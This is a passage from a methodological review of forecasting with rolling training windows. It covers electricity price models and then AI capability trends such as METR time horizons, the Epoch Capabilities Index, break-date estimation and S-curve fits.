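Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared several methods year by year. One of them, nearest neighbours, fits the model to the past days that most resemble the present in prices, fuel costs and expected demand, whenever they occurred. It also averages over different numbers of such days. These are the RMSEs for Germany, in euros per megawatt-hour:

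| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year window | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of all 673 windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| Average of six windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

The six-window average had its largest advantage over the two-year window in 2023, at 18%. One reason is that, of the six windows, only the three long ones contained the peak of August 2022 throughout 2023. In 2024 the advantage fell to 5%, and the peak dropped out of the long windows that summer. The average of all 673 windows did much worse than the six-window average in 2023, probably because most of its windows still included the peak.

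The results for Spain fit this explanation less well, since the advantage there was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. In New England the advantage was 10% in 2023, but in 2024 the six-window average was 3% worse than the two-year window, its only loss in the twelve comparisons. Germany and Spain went through the same gas crisis, so their results are not independent.

Nearest neighbours had the smallest error of the four methods in eleven of the twelve cases. The best number of past days to use was about 100 or fewer in volatile periods and 200 to 300 when prices were lower. Serafin and Nitka also added fuel prices, carbon prices and the demand not met by wind and solar power to the model. In Germany, this reduced the error of the nearest-neighbour method by 3% to 5% in three of the four years and made almost no difference in 2023. A model that includes the gas price can be trained on data from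 the crisis without the high prices of that period becoming the baseline for later forecasts.

More accurate forecasts did not always earn more money. In a simulation of a German battery that buys power in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one, the six-window average earned €5,534 in 2021, while nearest neighbours earned €5,125. Profit depends on the price difference between the two hours, so an error that affects both equally has little effect on it.

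### What current models use

In *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, Zaborowski and Weron compared averaging with change-point detection in four European markets from 2023 to 2025. The method that ranked first by mean absolute error across the markets took forecasts from every fourteenth window length and used a regression to select and weight them. A simple average of the 56-day and 728-day windows came third. By RMSE, a similar regression came first, a change-point method second and the two-year window alone third. The researchers tried 15 versions of the change-point method, so one of them could have ranked high partly by chance.

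Many forecasters still use a single window. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* refits its models every day on the last 364 days, because about a year seems to be the best single choice. *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2023) averages over windows of 44, 48 and 52 weeks. These windows share most of their data, so averaging offers little protection if a whole year of data is out of date.

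El Mahtout and Ziel combine several models and keep adjusting the weights according to recent performance. In Germany and Spain, the RMSE of their forecasts was 11% to 12% lower than that of the standard benchmarks. Their models also differ in structure from the benchmarks, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the changing weights.

Deep-learning models need more data, so discarding old prices can hurt their forecasts more. Elashhab and colleagues trained six such models on German data starting in 2018, 2020 or 2023, and tested them on 2024. The best start year differed between models. For one model, it was 2023 with the default settings and 2020 after tuning. They reported only the best start year for each model and did not repeat every experiment with different random starting values, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

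## AI time horizons: how the start date of the fit changes the forecast

Moving the start of the training window by a year can remove a large share of the data on AI time horizons, because a new data point is added only when a company releases a new model and someone tests it. An electricity forecaster, by contrast, gets 24 new prices a day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes these measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon h, and it does not measure how long a model works, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, described METR's benchmark as the best one available for extrapolating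 to very capable AI.

### From test results to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model tried every task about eight times.

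A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / H)^β)

H is the time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The other parameter, β, measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With an H of one hour and a β of 0.86, a model would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical of the 2025 data, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

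The second step is to fit a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time. The horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, so on an ordinary scale the last few models would determine nearly the whole fit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a straight line through the unlogged horizons and a hyperbola both fitted much worse. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown small changes in the data can move the curve's upper limit enormously.

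The line through the whole 2019–2025 record gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

### Three start dates

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task collection and re-estimated 14 models. It published doubling times for three start dates:

| First models in the fit | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
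| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

(The 2019 fit in the last column uses the original estimates for models from before 2023.)

Fits with later start dates give faster growth. If horizons had grown at one steady rate, all three start dates would give about the same rate. A line fitted from 2019 across a speed-up in 2024 would have a slope between the old rate and the new one, as in the worked example. Epoch AI has also found a speed-up in metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics.

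The pattern was weaker at an earlier forecast origin. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the long run (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days from 2024 models alone, but they wrote only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024" and based their main forecast on the long-run rate.

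Their caution was reasonable, because a slope fitted to a short window is imprecise. METR's estimates have typically had error bars of a factor of two in each direction, or a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If these errors are independent, a new record-setting model appears every two months and horizons really double every 131 days, a fit to two years of releases would give a doubling time between about 111 and 159 days 95% of the time. For a fit to one year, the range would be about 87 to 264 days. The revised data include only 11 models that were state of the art at release, some of them from 2023, and METR gave no interval for the fit from 2024.

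Real errors are partly shared between models, and the shared part has little effect on the slope of the trend. If the tasks happen to be too easy for every model, all the horizons are too long by a similar factor, and the line moves up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

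Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious. METR had measured human completion times for 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are overstated but the older models' are not. If the true doubling time were 131 days and the latest horizon were measured at twice its true length, the doubling time calculated from the first and last points would be 125 days over seven years but 96 days over one. One of the paper's main authors acknowledged in a January 2026 note for METR that such an error could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

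Changing the tasks had a similar effect. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower early points and higher late ones both make the fitted line steeper, which shortens the doubling time. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

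The time a task takes people may also be an uneven scale for its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length above that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration. This cannot explain the later growth, which was entirely above that range. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 113 days.

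### One starting point, three forecasts

Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was the latest model in the January data. A forecast that starts from its horizon and continues a constant doubling time is:

horizon after d days = 320 minutes × 2^(d / doubling time)

At 196.5 days per doubling, one year contains 1.86 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 3.6 and give about 1,160 minutes, or 19 hours. The last column shows when each rate would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work:

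| First models in the fit | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | One working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,612 hours | February 2027 |

The fastest-growing forecast is about 5 times the slowest-growing one after one year and 23 times after two. In linear forecasts of county populations, by contrast, the choice of base period had little effect on average error.

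In a one-year forecast, the starting level matters almost as much as the growth rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the 131-day doubling time, those starting points give forecasts of 20 and 84 hours. The ratio between them stays at 4.3 while differences in growth rate compound, so by the second year the choice of start date is a much larger source of uncertainty.

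All three forecasts assume that the doubling time stays constant. Some forecasters expect it to keep shrinking, because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have an infinite time horizon. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 1,310 days and the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. If each takes 5% less, the date moves to January 2033. According to the January note, changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter.

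### How the forecasts did

The original tasks allow a small test of the two doubling times. Later estimates put o3's horizon on these tasks at 94 minutes. Starting from o3's release in April 2025, the 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of 3.3 hours for November, and the 143-day doubling time from 2024 models gives 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks.

A second test came in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the three rates in the table would have given roughly 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. The fastest rate was again the closest, but the 95% intervals for the measurements (1.8 to 21 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6) included every forecast in both tests. Scoring forecasts on the day of a new record also favours fast rates, because the best measured horizon does not change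 between records.

The target date for the one-year forecasts was November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

These two results support different forecasts. The level of 27 hours is between the forecasts from the 2019 and 2023 fits, and to reach it from 320 minutes in a year, the horizon would have to double every 156 days. The reported rate is between those of the 2023 and 2024 fits, and would have taken Opus 4.5's horizon to 54 hours. The most likely reason for the mismatch is the new tasks, which could have lowered the estimates for all models, including Opus 4.5. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require measuring the starting model and the latest ones on the same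 tasks.

METR could not have avoided this by keeping the old tasks. All three forecasts were above 16 hours, and METR had warned since May that measurements above that length were unreliable because the old tasks included too few that the best models could not do. METR also does not measure every new model, and its data page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a horizon.

The November results show that fast growth continued for most of a year after the January fit, but they are too imprecise to show which of the fits from 2023 and 2024 is better.

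### A forecast revised after seven weeks

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted what the best AI time horizon would be at the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but it was still unclear whether growth had recently sped up. Cotra therefore chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

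On the original tasks, which were still current, the fit starting in 2023 would have given a time horizon of 26 hours for the end of December, and the fit starting in 2024 would have given 62 hours. Cotra's range therefore implied less than a 20% chance that the fastest of the three rates would continue.

Opus 4.6 arrived three weeks later. By 5 March, Cotra considered 24 hours implausibly low and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. This revision reflects both a higher starting level and a faster trend. The January median implied a doubling about every 178 days. At that rate, 12 hours in February would grow to about 43 hours by the end of the year, while reaching 100 hours would require a doubling every 108 days.

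The 12-hour estimate by itself was weak evidence for either, since the 7 hours implied by the long-run trend was well inside its interval. Cotra did not take the number literally and also relied on other evidence. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its collection would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

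Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A month-long project is easier to split into smaller pieces than a one-hour debugging task, so an AI that reliably handles tasks of a week or two might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project.

METR measured 27 hours in November, close to the January median and far below the March guess. The new tasks make this an unfair comparison, and the year had six weeks left. Still, Cotra moved the central forecast at least fourfold in seven weeks, when there was not yet enough data to distinguish a lasting change of trend from a noisy high reading. A forecast that kept some weight on the slower rate would have moved less and would have needed a wider range than January's.

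### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

Even a precise trend would describe only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. Kwa and colleagues tested models on some of METR's own software work and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. If that ratio applied to the latest models, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

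This lowers the level of the trend but doesn't necessarily change its slope. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the doubling time was only about 70 days.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is much larger and is growing. Naam compares benchmark horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how their models perform in internal research work, all at 80% success. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an estimate of about 12 minutes.

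The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50% success, and its 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth as long. That would make the 80% horizon about 5.4 hours and the ratio to OpenAI's figure about 27.

Impossible tasks could account for some of the rest, as Naam's critics have suggested. Suppose 15% of internal tasks are impossible, perhaps because the model lacks access to something it needs. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the success curve described earlier, this shortens the 80% horizon by another factor of five, even if the model is just as capable. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its collection, but a company's ordinary work will always include some.

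A large gap would remain, and other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

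The extrapolation depends heavily on whether the gap is constant. If horizons on real work are always 33 times shorter, they reach any given length five doublings later, or about 18 months at the rate METR reported in November. If they also grow more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. Naam's evidence for slower growth is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far less from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, but four months of data from one company is too short a window for a reliable growth rate.

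The evidence on the other side is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up AI research at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

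METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using a controlled experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study measures how much a model helps someone doing research instead of how well it does alone, but the task had a clear numerical target, which much of the work in Naam's comparison may lack.

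## AI capability indices: testing growth curves across the 2024 acceleration

METR's time horizons come from one collection of tasks, so an apparent speed-up could partly reflect the tasks METR chose. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into a second measure of AI capability over the same years.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely covers more than a few years of progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating a capability C for every model, along with a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark:

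expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 1, a hard one has D = 2, and both have α = 4. A model with C = 1.5 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with C = 2 should score 98% and 50%, so the hard benchmark separates the two models much better. If enough models have been tested on both benchmarks, the method can also compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

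Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Each new batch of results changes the whole fit, including the scores of old models. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in data ending in December 2025 and 153.3 in September 2026. A backtest on current scores therefore uses some information that nobody had at the forecast origin, as does a backtest on revised economic statistics. Most revisions are about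 one point, which is small compared with recent growth of 14 points a year.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI used an expanding window to test eight growth curves. The simplest was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and a second for all others. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. A third was a line that could bend once if the data favored it. The other five steepened smoothly and ranged from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

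The researchers fitted each curve to four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding tasks. They chose the first origins so that every curve had at least four or five points to fit. The first origins were January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

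At each origin they calculated the RMSE for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had chosen the six-month figure in advance as the main score. It averages over the whole six months, so it is usually lower than the error at exactly six months.

The separate lines gave the best forecasts across the index, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration more strongly than it supports any particular curve. The conclusions held when Epoch AI changed how it selected models, and when it interpolated between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

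A single straight line gave the most accurate forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that scores on this benchmark gained less from the new training methods because models get only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. The test was also less able to detect a break on WeirdML. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and every forecast started after the change because the first origin came four months after their release.

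The three measures that accelerated are not independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models and are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train for the tasks. The test includes many forecasts but essentially only one change of trend, and only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between the index's first origin and April 2026.

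### What a forecaster could have known

There were no reasoning models in June 2024, so the second line could not be fitted at that origin. Epoch AI did not explain how it handled such origins. It could have used the single line until reasoning models appeared, but then both methods would have made the same forecasts from those origins and missed the break. It could also have left those origins out, but that would have excluded the separate lines' worst errors from the test.

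The table is a small reconstruction from the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. It shows what least-squares lines through the record-setting models would have forecast for GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025. The single line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Origin | Record-setting reasoning models so far | Forecast, single line | Forecast, reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
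| June 2024 | 0 | 131.3 | no line |
| September 2024 | 1 | 136.4 | no slope |
| December 2024 | 2 | 142.1 | 157.3 |
| End of March 2025 | 3 | 144.8 | 150.4 |

When fitted to two reasoning models, the separate line is about as wrong as the single line, but in the opposite direction. With three, it is almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because three noisy points determine a slope poorly. Fitting separate lines could not have helped anyone forecast the break, but it could have improved forecasts starting about half a year afterward.

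A forecaster would also have needed to know that this was the right way to split the data. Epoch AI's September update classifies every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model and earlier models as non-reasoning, with seven listed exceptions. In October 2024 it was not obvious that reasoning models would set every later record, but OpenAI had announced o1 as a new kind of model. A forecaster who took that seriously could have dated the possible break at once, without waiting for a statistical test.

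Models that came out after the April report allow a fairer test, because by then the researchers had already chosen the split. These forecasts use only records up to March 2026:

| Models in the fit | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models only | 159.4 | 161.1 |
| All records since March 2023 | 158.5 | 160.2 |
| All records since March 2022 | 156.5 | 157.9 |
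| Actual score | 161.7 | 162.5 |

The reasoning line was the most accurate, but it beat the single line from 2023 by less than a point. By 2026, reasoning models made up most of the records, so the single line had largely caught up. Starting the single line one year earlier, which adds only GPT-3.5, made a larger difference than separating the two kinds of model.

All these forecasts were too low, which might suggest a further acceleration. The next record was less surprising. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Epoch AI added the model after 1 September, and the reasoning line from March rises from 164 on that date to 167 in mid-November.

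### Detecting the speed-up as it happens

Ho and colleagues ran a backtest from a single origin. They fitted a line to the best models up to the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the next year of progress. They chose the date to be as unfavorable as possible, right before the first reasoning models came out.

Their small error seems to conflict with the reconstruction above, in which a line fitted in June 2024 was 19 points too low for GPT-5. The choice of early models may explain part of the difference. LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 16 points lower. Adding it to the June 2024 fit raises the slope from 2.3 to 9.3 points a year and the forecast for GPT-5 from 131 to 140. With only half a dozen points, the choice of the first one can affect the forecast more than the choice of method. Ho and colleagues also found that including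 their sparse data from before 2023 made the underestimate larger.

They then tested how soon their method could detect a future acceleration. They simulated models and benchmarks in which capabilities suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the best models, letting the fit choose the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it.

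With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months. Noise affected the delay far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The fast detection and the false alarms probably have the same cause. A slope estimated from a few months of data after a bend is very uncertain and can easily look twice as steep as the old one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled its pace, and that the method would always detect such a change. At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm raises that chance to only 40%. Economists' monitoring methods limit false alarms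 but react slowly. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

In the real data, the fitted slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the published index. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the study's twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. With the data from before 2023 included, the increase was about 1.7-fold. Given the high rate of false alarms, this result alone would be weak evidence of an acceleration. Epoch AI's later test is stronger because it scored forecasts on data not used in the fit.

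### When the speed-up began

Epoch AI also used 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025 to estimate the date of the break. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

They then resampled the models 2,000 times and repeated the fit. The middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two connected lines scored better than a single line in about 80% of the samples on the stricter of two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

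The whole interval for the index's break date ends before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. This counts against the theory that they caused the acceleration, but the method may have moved the date. Epoch AI required the two trend lines to meet at the break, which rules out a sudden jump. Its September 2026 fit has no such requirement, and the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A jump that coincides with a trend break can therefore make the break look earlier than it was.

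Progress may also have sped up before reasoning models. The best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4, then reached 130.0 in less than four months with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are uncertain by several points, so they can't establish whether progress sped up then. Developers were also making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, and this change had no single starting date.

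For someone forecasting today, the exact date of the acceleration matters less than the slope since then. The 90% interval for that slope was 13 to 18 points a year. Over two years, the difference between the two ends of that interval is 10 points, or two doublings of the time horizon at the index's original conversion rate.

### A forecast for one benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a rolling-origin test to choose a forecasting method, then published a forecast for a specific date. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size and tested each method on the last three groups in turn, using an expanding training window.

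Two of the six methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from either the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure was a common factor that the researchers extracted from several benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The table gives each method's RMSE for the best models, in percentage points:

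| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasting through a general measure of capability helped when the input was the release date. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo rating for their published forecasts because almost every leading model had one, even though it ranked second. The ranking is uncertain because each test group contained only a few record-setting models and some test periods lasted just two months.

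"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with only simple tools and prompts would solve 54%. According to the paper, both figures might be too low because nearly all its data came from before reasoning models.

The higher forecast was about six points too high. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the best scores published by January. The forecast was still good for one made early in 2025, when the best public setup with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%. A no-change forecast from that score would have been about 19 points too low.

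The forecast for a score can be too high even when capabilities grow faster than expected. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that agents could eventually reach 100%, but benchmarks often contain faulty problems that lower the highest possible score. If 7% of the problems were impossible, scaling the forecast down in proportion would give 81%. The 2024 and early 2025 scores may also have overstated the trend, because different teams had tuned their setups to this benchmark. One result is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

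### An S-curve already past its steepest point

A benchmark score has to level off eventually, and time horizons might too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out in November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth in the time horizon should already have been slowing when the paper came out in February 2026.

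Their S-curve had a mean square error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured these errors in minutes, which gives the last few models most of the weight, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. The comparison therefore favors the S-curve, which they had fitted to match those models. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

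Later results provide the missing test of the S-curve. Such a curve is steepest at half its upper limit. METR had measured 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 for Grok 4 that July, so the limit must be close to 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, but its 95% interval started at 109 minutes, so this did not rule out the S-curve. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, well above the limit, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, exceeded it. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is higher still.

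Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible forecasting model, in which an AI model's time horizon depends on its basic capability multiplied by a gain from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. The basic part was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning part would be steepest in June 2026. The resulting forecasts stayed close to those of METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

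A plateau is harder to test for because METR changed its tasks during 2026. A seven-month doubling time starting from o3 gives a time horizon of almost 7 hours in July 2026. If the reasoning part was then about halfway to its limit and the basic part had almost stopped growing, the overall limit would be around 13 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, about twice that limit. Epoch AI's index, which does not depend on METR's tasks, rose by about 9 points between November 2025 and June 2026 and by a further 3 or 4 with GPT-6 Astra. The index rose more slowly than the trend over the summer, but not slowly enough to count as a plateau.

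These results refute the limit implied by the first curve and make the second one unlikely. They don't rule out a plateau at a higher level. Ge and colleagues described their model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and argued more generally that continued growth might require another breakthrough as important as reasoning. An S-curve looks almost exponential until it nears its steepest point, so the data up to any origin can fit both a continuing trend and one that is about to slow.
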